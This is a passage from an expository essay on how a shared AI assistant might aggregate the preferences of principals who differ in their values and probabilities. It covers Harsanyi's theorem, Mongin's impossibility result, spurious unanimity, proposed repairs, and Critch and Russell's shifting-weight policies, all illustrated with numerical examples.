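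Both egalitarian calculations need more information about people than Harsanyi's sum does. The sum requires only comparable units, so adding 5 to all of Ana's utilities doesn't change its ranking. With square roots, the same change makes Ana count as already well off, and the expected sum of square roots is then higher for giving Ben the whole slot (3.24) than for the split (2.96). Somebody has to decide what counts as zero for each principal, and the principals' choices between lotteries don't reveal it.

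### Compromises between the two

The obvious compromise is a weighted average of the two egalitarian scores, with weight λ on the ex ante score and 1 − λ on the ex post score. Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin derived a more general version from axioms. For the slot, the toss scores 1 + 0.41λ and the split scores 1.26, so an assistant with λ at 0.5 still picks the split against both people's wishes. With λ at 0.7 it picks the toss, but it would return to the split if half a slot were worth 0.45 instead of 0.4, and both people would still reject that choice. For any λ below 1, there is some value of half a slot at which the assistant picks a split that both people reject.

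The average also shares the drawback of Diamond's view. Suppose a draw delays the start of the job and the winner gets only 0.95. With λ at 0.7, the delayed toss scores 1.26, while giving Ana the slot at once scores 1. The assistant therefore holds the draw, even though each possible result is worse by its own standards than Ana having the slot at once. Fleurbaey makes the general point that such averages can violate both statewise dominance and ex ante Pareto.

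Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more cautious rule, which scores an option by its lowest weighted average utility across several sets of weights over people and states. With the four sets of weights in Mongin and Pivato's example, giving Ana the slot scores 0.3, tossing a coin scores 0.4, and an equal division worth 0.5 to each person scores 0.5. This ranking fits both intuitions, since the coin toss ranks above favouritism and a sure equal division ranks above the coin toss. But the split in the slot example, worth only 0.4 to each person, also scores 0.4. The rule therefore ranks the split equal to the toss, even though Ana and Ben both prefer the toss. If the split were worth slightly more, the rule would rank it above the toss.

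Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends the ex post approach against Diamond and removes one of its less attractive features, which is that a rule meant to penalize inequality also penalizes risk. In Mahtani's example, a gamble that gives Harry and Ian either 9 each or 0 each is better for both than a certain 4 each, and it creates no inequality. Yet the expected sum of square roots is 3 for the gamble and 4 for the sure thing, so the rule ranks the gamble lower.

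Fleurbaey's criterion first replaces each outcome with its "equal-equivalent", the utility that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value. When everyone gets the same utility, the equal-equivalent is that utility, so the gamble scores 4.5 and wins. According to Mongin and Pivato, the criterion satisfies ex ante Pareto whenever both options always leave all the principals equally well off, and whenever neither option involves risk. The toss meets neither condition. With square roots, the equal-equivalent of one person having 1 and the other 0 is 0.25, so the toss scores 0.25, the same as giving Ana the slot, while the split scores 0.4, which leaves both Diamond's complaint and Ana and Ben's unresolved.

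### After the coin has landed

Rules that value a fair chance can also keep the assistant tossing the coin forever. Suppose Ana wins the toss. If the assistant still ranks its options as it did before, it ranks another toss above giving her the slot. The same happens after every toss, so nobody ever uses the computer. Harsanyi's sum doesn't have this problem, and neither does any rule that takes the expected value of a score for each final outcome.

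Epstein and Segal think the mistake is to judge the second decision as if the first toss had never happened, when Ben has already had his chance. In their solution, the assistant evaluates what it might do now together with what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. Giving Ana the slot then completes a plan that gave each of them a half chance, whereas tossing again makes it a plan that gave Ana a quarter chance and Ben three quarters. The first plan is better, so the assistant gives Ana the slot as promised.

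In one example, a system must divide one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and two units of money between two people. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and both units together are worth 3. The system maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. After the toss, the plan gives the winner 12 and the loser 2, for a product of 24. A system that starts afresh at this point would give the loser all the money, because that raises the product to 10 × 3 = 30. Under the updated rule, the system instead maximises *u*₁*u*₂ + 12*u*₁ + 2*u*₂, where person 1 is the winner. The original plan then scores 172, and giving the loser all the money scores 156. The winner has more weight under this rule because the loser would have received 12 if the toss had gone the other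 way.

An assistant can follow this rule only if it remembers which draws it has held. It also needs a start date for counting them, which Epstein and Segal say their theory doesn't supply. If Ben lost last week's draw too, he may think he is owed this week's slot, while Ana may think each week is separate. The office has to settle the date before the coin toss, because afterwards each will favour whichever date helps them.

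### What people choose for others

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people stand by a fair draw. Participants divided lottery tickets between two equally deserving households. One of the 20 tickets, 10 red and 10 blue, would win a cash prize. Household A already held all the red tickets, which it had done nothing to earn, and participants allocated the blue ones.

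Most people gave all 10 blue tickets to household B, which made the chances equal. The experimenters then told them that the winning ticket was blue and let them reallocate. Most now divided the blue tickets equally between A and B. This was the most common pattern, and it didn't fade with experience. Most participants had strict preferences, so they weren't picking at random among options they considered equal.

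Judged from the start, the first decision alone is fair, but the two together are not, because they give household A a 75% chance of winning. It wins half the time because the ticket is red, and half of the remaining time because of the reallocation. If participants had simply failed to foresee their change of mind, those who had seen themselves switch should have wanted to commit in advance. Roughly 40% did strictly prefer to commit, and roughly 30% strictly preferred to stay flexible. But those most likely to switch disproportionately wanted flexibility, and demand for commitment was highest among those least likely to switch. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many in this last group only wanted to avoid entering their choices twice.

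Andreoni and colleagues also asked participants to write a complete plan in advance. Many still gave B all the blue tickets and instructed the experimenters to divide them equally if a blue ticket won, which is hard to explain as a lapse. They conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule, roughly "treat people equally whenever their claims differ only by luck", which people apply afresh at each stage and don't regard as inconsistent.

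The prize was indivisible, so the experiment compared equal chances before the news with equal chances after it. It didn't offer a choice like the one between the toss and the split, where both people give something up for equality. The households also had no say. However, the results show that popular judgements of fairness, collected one decision at a time, can together produce a policy that undoes its own draws. If the assistant learned from such judgements, it would toss the coin for Ana and Ben and then offer the loser another toss.

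### The same choice in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Its total reward over one run of the task, called an episode, is its return. In the multi-objective version, the return is a list of numbers, which can have one entry for each principal, and the designer chooses a function *W* to turn the list into a single score. The designer must also choose when to apply it:

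*W*(E[*R*₁], …, E[*R*ₙ]) or E[*W*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ)],

where *R*ᵢ is principal *i*'s return and E is the expected value. Researchers in the field call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. They are the ex ante and ex post calculations in the table above. If *W* is a weighted sum the two agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With square roots, a system trained on the first learns to toss the coin, and one trained on the second learns to split the slot.

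The choice of criterion also affects what the system has to learn. Under the first criterion, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, as in the coin toss. Under the second, randomising never helps, but the best action can depend on how much each principal has received so far in the episode, so the system has to keep track of those amounts.

The second criterion's result depends on the length of an episode. Suppose the assistant schedules two evenings, and utilities add up across them. If each evening is its own episode, the assistant splits the slot both times, and Ana and Ben get 0.8 each in total. If both evenings form one episode, splitting twice scores 1.79, but giving Ana the first evening and Ben the second scores 2. Each then gets a return of 1, which both prefer to 0.8. The assistant can find this plan only if it still knows on the second evening who had the first and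 the designer applies the square root to each person's two-evening total. If the designer instead applies it to each evening's reward and then adds the results, the assistant splits the slot both times.

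## Principals who disagree about the probabilities

The weighted sums so far assume that Ana, Ben and the assistant use the same probabilities, but Ana and Ben disagree about when tonight's maintenance work will end. In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin proved that when people disagree about probabilities as well as about outcomes, the premises of Harsanyi's theorem contradict each other.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and the assistant all satisfy Savage's axioms, so that each maximises expected utility with personal probabilities. Suppose also that Ana and Ben differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, but rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way (both would rather split the slot than leave it unused). Then no ranking by the assistant satisfies both Pareto indifference and strict Pareto. The assistant can still satisfy weak Pareto, but only by copying one person's utilities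 or one person's probabilities, which Mongin (2015) describes in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* as a form of dictatorship.

### Why the sum breaks down

Suppose a plan leads to outcome *x* if the work ends early and to outcome *y* if it ends late. Ana gives an early finish probability *p*₁, Ben gives it *p*₂, and the assistant gives it *q*. Their utility functions for outcomes are *U*₁, *U*₂ and *V*. The proof, which Mongin and Pivato sketch for two states, starts as Harsanyi's does. Pareto indifference makes the assistant's expected utility a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's, so if we leave out the constant,

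*qV*(*x*) + (1 − *q*)*V*(*y*) = *a*₁*p*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *a*₁(1 − *p*₁)*U*₁(*y*) + *a*₂*p*₂*U*₂(*x*) + *a*₂(1 − *p*₂)*U*₂(*y*).

The two sides must be equal for every plan. Changing only *x* shows that *V* must combine Ana's and Ben's utilities in the ratio *a*₁*p*₁ to *a*₂*p*₂. Changing only *y* shows that the ratio must also be *a*₁(1 − *p*₁) to *a*₂(1 − *p*₂). Since *V* is a single function, these ratios must be the same, and with positive weights that happens only if *p*₁ = *p*₂.

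For example, with equal weights and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the assistant would have to count Ana's utility 1.5 times as much as Ben's after an early finish, and the reverse after a late finish.

If Ana and Ben have the same probabilities, the four terms combine into two and the result is Harsanyi's sum. The terms also combine if Ana and Ben have the same utilities. The assistant then adopts those utilities, and its probability for an early finish is a weighted average of Ana's and Ben's, a rule called linear pooling. The only other way to satisfy the equation is to give Ana or Ben a weight of zero, which strict Pareto excludes.

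Mongin and Pivato report that the contradiction remains even if the assistant gives up independence and satisfies only statewise dominance. It disappears if the assistant may value the same outcome differently in different states, which is roughly how the shifting weights in Critch and Russell's policies work. But the assistant's choices then no longer determine a unique set of probabilities, so nobody can treat any particular set as its beliefs.

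### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose the assistant offers Ana and Ben a bet on the maintenance work, and their forecasts are closer than before. Ana thinks an early finish has probability 0.6, and Ben thinks 0.4. If the work ends early, Ben pays 12 hours of computing credit and Ana receives 10. If it ends late, Ana pays 12 and Ben receives 10. The computer's owner keeps the other two hours as a fee. Each hour counts as one unit of utility.

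| | Early finish | Late finish | Expected, by own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −12 | +1.2 |
| Ben | −12 | +10 | +1.2 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | |

Ana expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, and Ben's calculation is the same with the states swapped. Both want the bet, so strict Pareto requires the assistant to prefer it to doing nothing. Yet the total is −2 in either state, so an assistant that weights Ana and Ben equally rejects the bet whatever probabilities it uses.

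Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. Ana and Ben disagree about which state is likelier and about which state should bring the gain, and the two disagreements cancel out. Such cases are easy to construct because any difference in probabilities is enough. Suppose Ana gives an early finish a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.7, so both think it likely. The assistant can add a die roll and ask about the event "an early finish and a roll of four or less", which has a probability of about 0.53 for Ana and 0.47 for Ben. Both therefore prefer a rule that gives the slot to Ana if the event happens and to Ben if it doesn't over the opposite rule.

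Mongin concludes that we should give up the Pareto principle in such cases. Anyone who ranks options for others needs reasons, and Mongin argues that a bare preference isn't one, so the reasons have to come from whatever lies behind people's preferences. Here Ana's reasons conflict with Ben's. Their agreement therefore gives the assistant no reason to choose the bet, although Mongin adds that it gives no reason to reject the bet either.

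Mongin's main example is a poor country that could have a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and habits to replace the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect so little traffic that the bridge will be a small convenience and leave the old way of life intact. Mongin thinks the international organisation that would pay for the bridge shouldn't treat this unanimous support as a reason to build it.

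The argument doesn't depend on anybody being irrational, so it is hard to answer by asking people to think harder. But it also counts against much ordinary trade. People buy and sell shares because they disagree about what will happen, and, as Mongin and Pivato point out, mainstream economists generally approve. Some economists want to regulate trades that happen only because people's beliefs differ. Others doubt that a regulator can separate these trades from the rest. Mongin and Pivato cite a paradox by Crès and Tvede, in which a regulator who deals consistently with several related non-speculative trades must authorise every trade, including speculative ones.

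If Ana gets the slot after an early finish and Ben gets it after a late one, the slot is fully used either way, and the only mistake is that one of them was too optimistic. The bet on credit wastes two hours whatever the outcome, so an assistant has much better grounds for refusing it than for refusing the agreement about the slot.

### Unanimity where the probabilities agree

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known repair, which limits the Pareto condition to events whose probability everyone agrees on. Ana and Ben agree about the coin, so the assistant must still rank the coin toss above the split. The condition doesn't apply to any bet on the maintenance work, because they disagree about that. Gilboa and his colleagues used a duel to illustrate the danger of the unrestricted condition, since two people will both agree to fight if each expects to survive.

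This restriction removes the contradiction. The assistant's utility for outcomes must be a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. The weights in the average needn't match the weights in the sum, so an office could give Ana's and Ben's utilities equal weight while trusting Ana's forecasts more.

People can agree about a probability because each lacks information the other has. Mongin and Pivato give the example of a card drawn from a deck with one joker. Before anyone looks, the card has a 0.49 probability of being red, 0.49 of being black, and 0.02 of being the joker. Ana and Ben can jointly bet either that it is a suit card or that it is the joker, and each gets 100 if the bet wins.

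Ana now learns privately that the card isn't black, and Ben learns privately that it isn't red.

| | Red | Joker | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Ana, after | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ben, after | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Both principals expect 96 from betting on a suit card and 4 from betting on the joker. They have the same utilities and agree that the joker has a 4 per cent chance, so even the restricted condition requires the assistant to bet on a suit card. But their two reports together show that the card is neither black nor red, so it must be the joker. Anyone who combines the reports should therefore bet on the joker, even though both principals prefer to bet on a suit card.

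Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance. A defender of averaging could reply that the rule is meant for people's opinions before they receive private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that the line between opinion and information is partly conventional, and that policy-relevant opinions nearly always reflect some information already. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, add that anyone who knows enough about Ana's and Ben's beliefs to apply the restricted condition can already see what each has ruled out.

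Sometimes the assistant has to infer each principal's information from a single number. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn with a few white balls and many black ones, and put it back. Neither sees the other's ball. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and the assistant asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew black says 90 per cent, because the other person probably drew black too. Someone who drew white says 10 per cent. If both say 10 per cent, averaging their answers gives 10 per cent, but the assistant should conclude that both drew white and that the number is certainly even.

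Ana and Ben would reach the same conclusion if they heard each other's answers once. Mongin conjectures that other examples need many rounds, and he relates this to Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem. Aumann proved that people who start from the same probabilities cannot end up with different ones if their final probabilities are common knowledge. An assistant should therefore share what each person has said, unless they object, and ask again before it averages anything.

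When everyone receives the same new evidence, the result of averaging also depends on whether the assistant averages before or after updating. Suppose Ana thinks an early finish is 90 per cent likely and Ben thinks it is 10 per cent likely, so the average is 50 per cent. They then receive a progress report that is four times as likely if the work will finish early as if it won't. If the assistant averages first and then updates, it gets 80 per cent. If Ana and Ben update first, they move to 97 and 31 per cent, which average only 64 per cent. Pivato and Tchouante report that Franz Dietrich obtained a similar theorem with geometric averages, which avoid this mismatch. Here the geometric method gives 80 per cent in either order. It also solves the card example, because a colour that either person has excluded stays excluded. This is also a weakness, because one person's mistaken certainty would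 override everyone else's evidence.

### Ruling out bets

Another group of repairs tries to identify bets directly. Under no-betting Pareto, which Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler introduced in 2014, a unanimous preference counts only if there is a single set of probabilities under which the preferred option would be at least as good for everyone. None of the principals has to hold those probabilities.

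The bet on credit fails because no single probability of an early finish makes it good for both Ana and Ben. Ana gains only if that probability is at least 0.55, and Ben only if it is at most 0.45. The rule that gives Ana the slot after an early finish and Ben the slot after a late one passes, because it is better for both than the split at any probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The restricted condition of 2004 would not apply here, because Ana and Ben disagree about how likely the maintenance work is to finish early.

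Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an expected-utility system will accept the rule. Suppose Ana and Ben hold their original forecasts of 80 and 30 per cent, and both still prefer the rule to the split. An assistant that uses Ana's forecast and gives Ben three times her weight scores the rule at 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 and the split at 0.4 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.6. It therefore rejects the rule, even though the rule passes the test and both principals prefer it.

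Shiri Alon and Gabrielle Gayer use a stricter test, Consensus Pareto. Every principal must think, by her own probabilities, that the option is better for everybody. Ana wants the bet on credit, but by her forecast Ben would lose 3.2 hours on average, so the bet fails the test. The test is easy to explain to users because the assistant only has to ask Ana whether she thinks the bet is good for Ben too.

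Neither test deals with complementary ignorance. In the card example, Ana and Ben have the same interests and each sincerely believes that betting on a suit card is better for both.

### Keeping values and forecasts apart

Pivato and Tchouante argue that the theorems about averages cover too much, because they address both an ethical question (how to weigh Ana against Ben) and a factual one (how likely the work is to end early). They see no reason for one theorem to resolve both. Their solution uses events about which people almost agree, even though their other beliefs differ widely.

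Ana and Ben may disagree by hours about when the maintenance will end. But if the computer records the time to the millisecond, both will think the final digit about as likely to be even as odd. The idea goes back to Henri Poincaré, who used it to explain why people agree about the odds on a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works. The economist Mark Machina named it almost-objective uncertainty. If people's beliefs about a number between 0 and 1 are spread smoothly enough, they will agree more closely about the probabilities of its later decimal digits than of its earlier ones, and in the limit they agree exactly.

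Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto condition only to preferences in this limit. They prove that the condition then holds exactly when the group's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. This result does not constrain the group's probabilities, so an office could choose weights for Ana and Ben and then take its forecast of the maintenance work from whichever source has the best record.

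They offer a second condition for groups that do want to derive a forecast from their members' opinions. It covers only options with two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees on how to rank those outcomes. If each member has a single set of probabilities, the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of the members'. The card example counts against this condition, because a bet on the joker has two outcomes and both people prefer winning. The first condition is more useful for an assistant that has better evidence than its users' averaged guesses.

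### Sets of beliefs

Perhaps the contradiction arises only because Savage's axioms require exact probabilities. Ana might instead put the chance of an early finish between 50 and 80 per cent, and prefer one option to another only if it is better throughout that range. Economists call these Bewley preferences. They are incomplete, because Ana has no preference between two options if each is better in part of the range.

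Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that the Pareto condition then requires the assistant's utility to be a weighted sum again, and its range of probabilities to lie inside the range of every principal with a positive weight. If Ben's range is 30 to 60 per cent, the assistant can use anything from 50 to 60 and give weight to both principals. If Ben's range is 30 to 40, the principals' ranges don't overlap, so the assistant must ignore one of them.

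This is a real improvement, since people need only overlap instead of matching exactly. But it depends on ranges with sharp edges. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets some probabilities be more plausible than others. Each person has a function *c*(*p*), which is 0 for the probabilities she finds most plausible and larger for the rest. She considers *L* at least as good as *M* if, for every *p*,

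*U*(*L*, *p*) + *c*(*p*) ≥ *U*(*M*, *p*),

where *U*(*L*, *p*) is her expected utility from *L* if *p* is correct. The less plausible a probability is, the larger the loss it must involve before it can stop her from accepting *L*.

Nakamura proves that, if the assistant has preferences of this kind too and each principal cares about something that leaves the others indifferent, the Pareto condition implies

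*c*₀(*p*) ≥ max(*a*₁*c*₁(*p*), *a*₂*c*₂(*p*)) for every *p*,

where *c*₀ is the assistant's function and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the weights. By definition *c*₀ must equal 0 somewhere. If both weights are positive, *c*₁ and *c*₂ must then be 0 at that same place, so Ana and Ben must share a most plausible probability. If her best guess is 55 per cent and his is 54, the assistant has to ignore one of them, even if both regard everything from 30 to 80 per cent as nearly as plausible.

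In practice such a small difference shouldn't matter much. With exact forecasts of 55 and 54 per cent, no bet on the slot can give both Ana and Ben an expected gain of even 0.005 over a fair coin. An assistant that refused all such bets would violate the Pareto condition only slightly. The theorem is a stronger objection to the idea that vague beliefs would remove the contradiction.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, reach an even harsher result by taking into account people who withhold judgement. They use a condition that seems like a minimal way to respect people's doubts, which is that if nobody considers *L* at least as good as *M*, the group shouldn't either.

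In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to each. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Both think the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she doesn't judge the status quo to be at least as good. Neither does Bob, because he expects 10 at 0.2. Under the condition, the group therefore can't judge the status quo to be at least as good either. But the reform's values to Ann and Bob add up to −40 in both states, so with equal weights the status quo is better at every probability.

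Ann and Bob hold the same range of probabilities, but each relies on a different part of it. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the condition generally forces the group to follow only one person's utilities. The group can give weight to several people only if they all hold the same single, exact probability. Their remedy is to apply the condition only where people rank the relevant outcomes alike. The group must then keep, for every combination of its members' plausible probabilities, at least one weighted average of them. This stops the group from discarding forecasts it finds inconvenient, but it doesn't address conflicts of interest, which still have to be settled through the weights.

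### What a better-informed agent should do

All these repairs are ways of deciding which agreements deserve respect. The argument for overriding two patients who both prefer the treatment for the slight impairment applies even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, base it on the general principle that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, you should rank them that way before you know the state.

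In one example, a stranger called Teresa can treat two children who are going blind. One medicine leaves each child with a utility of 0.8. The other leaves one child at 1 and the other at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the better off one. The first medicine is better in both states only if we give extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. Teresa does this, but many people are less concerned about the worse off than she is.

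The bet on credit doesn't need that concern. An assistant that simply adds up Ana's and Ben's hours would reject the bet if it knew the finish would be early, and also if it knew the finish would be late. The principle is therefore more persuasive when people disagree about probabilities than in the case for which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve designed it. The principle gives no guidance when the best option depends on the state, as it does for any gamble that only one person takes.

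Their argument is even stronger if the decision-maker knows more than the people concerned. Suppose Teresa knows that the second medicine will leave Bill at 0.65, while Bill's guardian thinks it has an even chance of leaving him at 1. She can't justify giving it to Bill on the grounds that his guardian approved. If she doesn't know but could easily find out, she should. Likewise, an assistant that has read the maintenance log shouldn't let Ana bet on an early finish that the log rules out.

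Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make an exception for someone whom each person has charged with looking after his expected interest. Such an agent "may well have good reason to do what both prefer", whereas Teresa is a stranger who is free to use her own medicine as she likes. An office assistant is much closer to the agent's position than to Teresa's, and the credit belongs to Ana and Ben. The exception applies better when people agree under shared uncertainty than when their agreement rests on a mistake the agent could correct.

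Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object to any method that, like Teresa's, evaluates final outcomes first. An outcome in one description is another gamble in a more detailed description. Their *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (2003) shows that adding detail can reverse the group's preference, even though each member's preferences stay the same, and that the reversals may continue as the detail increases.

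In the bet on credit, for example, if the assistant's model contains only the outcome "they bet", Ana and Ben each value it at 1.2, the total is 2.4, and the assistant approves. If the model distinguishes an early finish from a late one, the total is −2 and the assistant refuses. Now suppose Ana and Ben also disagree about whether the credit will still be useful next month, so that after an early finish Ana's gain of 10 is a 40 per cent chance of gaining 25, and Ben's loss of 12 is a 60 per cent chance of losing 20. The total is then 5 if the credit is useful and 0 if it isn't. If the same holds with the roles reversed after a late finish, the assistant approves again.

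*Stable Aggregation of Preferences* finds more generally that any rule of this kind, apart from exceptional ones, must be unstable, and that under one further condition the reversals never end. Ex ante Pareto avoids the problem because Ana and Ben want the bet at every level of detail. The reversals do stop once the model separates all the events Ana and Ben disagree about, since further detail then leaves the expected total unchanged. Hild and his co-authors would answer that nobody knows when a model has reached that point. Mongin and Pivato accept that the objection counts against a purely ex post method, but see it as a reason to look for compromises, not to return to unrestricted ex ante Pareto.

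### Using the assistant's own probabilities

A simpler repair is to evaluate everyone's prospects with the assistant's probabilities. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that Harsanyi's theorem implicitly requires agreed probabilities, and that imposing a single distribution on everyone meets this requirement. The assistant then maximises

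*W*(*L*) = *a*₁E*q*[*U*₁(*L*)] + … + *a*ₙE*q*[*U*ₙ(*L*)],

where E*q* is the expected value under the assistant's probabilities *q*. This is Harsanyi's sum, and the contradiction is gone.

But the preferences in the sum are no longer the ones people have. They are what Pitis calls "ideal" preferences. If the assistant thinks an early finish has a probability of 0.5, it calculates that the bet gives Ana and Ben an expected loss of 1 each and concludes that both are against it, although both have asked for it. The assistant applies its own probabilities in the same way to every later agreement that depends on what they believe. The sum satisfies the Pareto condition for the preferences the assistant assigned to them, but can violate it for their own.

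People have some reason to accept this. A utility can't be wrong in the way a forecast can, and Mongin and Pivato mention the common objection that ex ante Pareto extends people's authority over their own values to questions of fact. Most users would rather have a scheduler that uses the maintenance log than one that defers to their guesses. Pitis also observes that letting principals bargain from their own beliefs gives worse results when the agent is better informed, and suggests trying to reconcile those beliefs first.

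The repair is harder to defend when the assistant's forecast is no better than the principals' forecasts, or when the principals can leave. Two companies considering a shared system will each judge it by their own forecasts. Each expects to gain 1.2 from a design that allows the bet and nothing from one that refuses it, so both will prefer the first. Telling them in advance that the refusal saves them a combined two hours may not change their minds, because each expects the loss to fall on the other.

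## Policies over time: settling bets and differing discount rates

When principals have different beliefs, a shared system can let them bet against each other through its later choices. Critch and Russell worked out what such a system must do at each step for its policy to be Pareto-optimal by the principals' own beliefs. It starts with a weight for each principal. After each observation, it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had given to the observation. Influence over the system's later choices therefore shifts toward the principals who predict better.

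### Two decision problems and a hidden coin

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob share a robot. The proof first represents each person's view of the robot's task as a separate partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model in which an agent acts in steps and sees only part of its surroundings. Alice's POMDP contains the states she thinks the world could be in, the effects she expects each action to have, what she expects the robot to observe in each state, and the utility she attaches to each course of events. Bob's POMDP contains his own versions of these. The two POMDPs need to share only the robot's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of steps, so that the same policy can run in both.

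By the Polytope Lemma, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Each expectation now uses that person's own probabilities. Critch and Russell scale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as the probabilities of an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and her utility function is the one to maximise. If it lands on Bob's side, the same is true of his. The robot never sees the coin. Its expected payoff in this combined problem is

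*w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂],

which is the same weighted sum as before. Finding a Pareto-optimal policy for two people who disagree therefore reduces to finding the best policy for one agent that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in.

Such an agent learns about the coin from what it observes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on Alice's side is proportional to *w*₁ times the probability that her beliefs gave to the observations so far. At each step, the robot should choose the action *a* that maximises

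*w*₁*P*₁(*o*)E₁[*U*₁ | *o*, *a*] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)E₂[*U*₂ | *o*, *a*],

where *o* stands for everything it has observed, *P*₁(*o*) is the probability Alice's beliefs gave to those observations in view of the robot's own past actions, and the expectations assume that the robot follows the policy afterwards. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are always equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

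The coin is only a device for the proof. It is an odd one because it ties a question of fact to a question of value, so that the robot treats evidence that Alice was right about the world as a reason to do what she wants. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) acknowledges that many would regard this as a confusion, but says it follows from Pareto optimality and isn't an extra assumption.

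### The cake

The robot is about to find a cake, which it can give to Alice, give to Bob or split equally between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green.

If the robot always shares the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, and the recursion produces it from equal starting weights:

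| Colour seen | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.45 | 0.05 | 13.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

The last three columns show the weighted sum for each action. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 gives the same policy as equal weights.

A robot with fixed weights can't match this policy. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Once the robot has seen the cake, nothing is uncertain, so it compares 30*r* for giving Alice the cake, 20 for sharing it and 30(1 − *r*) for giving it to Bob. If *r* is below 1/3, Bob gets the cake whatever its colour. If *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, they share it, and if *r* is above 2/3, Alice gets it. Critch and Russell also check the borderline cases, where the robot is indifferent between two options and could let the colour decide. When *r* is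 exactly 1/3, those options are sharing the cake and giving it to Bob, so Alice never gets more than half. When *r* is exactly 2/3, they are sharing it and giving it to Alice, so Bob never gets more than half. With any fixed weights, at least one of Alice and Bob therefore expects no more than 20.

The 27s come from forecasts that can't both be right. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, the bet is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to each of them, which is less than each would get by sharing. The total is 30 with the bet and 40 without it, whichever colour appears, so this is a case of spurious unanimity. The bet also fails the no-betting test, because it benefits Alice only if the chance of red is above two thirds and Bob only if it is below one third.

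Milder disagreements do less harm. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure, each would expect the bet to be worth 18, and the robot would cut the cake in half. The weights would still shift to 0.6 and 0.4, but not far enough to change the robot's choice.

### Influence as a stake

The forum post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* describes the change in weights as a pool of bets. Each principal stakes all her weight every time, divided among the possible observations in proportion to her probabilities. Alice puts 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, and Bob does the reverse. If the cake is red, the principals divide the whole pot in proportion to their stakes on red, so Alice ends up with 0.9 and Bob with 0.1. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers, as does the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet.

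The post also points out that a self-interested person wouldn't usually bet like this. Most small changes in weight don't affect what the robot does, but a few change its action. Someone bargaining for herself would care a great deal about those few and ignore the rest, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them. The bets make sense as parts of a Pareto-optimal policy, even when a principal would have no reason to accept a particular bet on its own.

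Over a long period, the effect can be large. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and use the rule to allocate the computing slot for twenty evenings. Ana thinks the maintenance work finishes early on 80 per cent of evenings, Ben thinks 30 per cent, and neither ever changes their mind. It actually finishes early on ten of the twenty evenings, so her forecast is wrong by 30 percentage points and his by 20. Each early finish multiplies Ana's weight by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.3, and each late finish multiplies them by 0.2 and 0.7. Together, one early and one late finish multiply her weight by 0.16 and his by 0.21. After twenty evenings, her weight is 7 per cent of his, and she needs three early finishes in a row to win the slot again.

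### An experiment on a frozen lake

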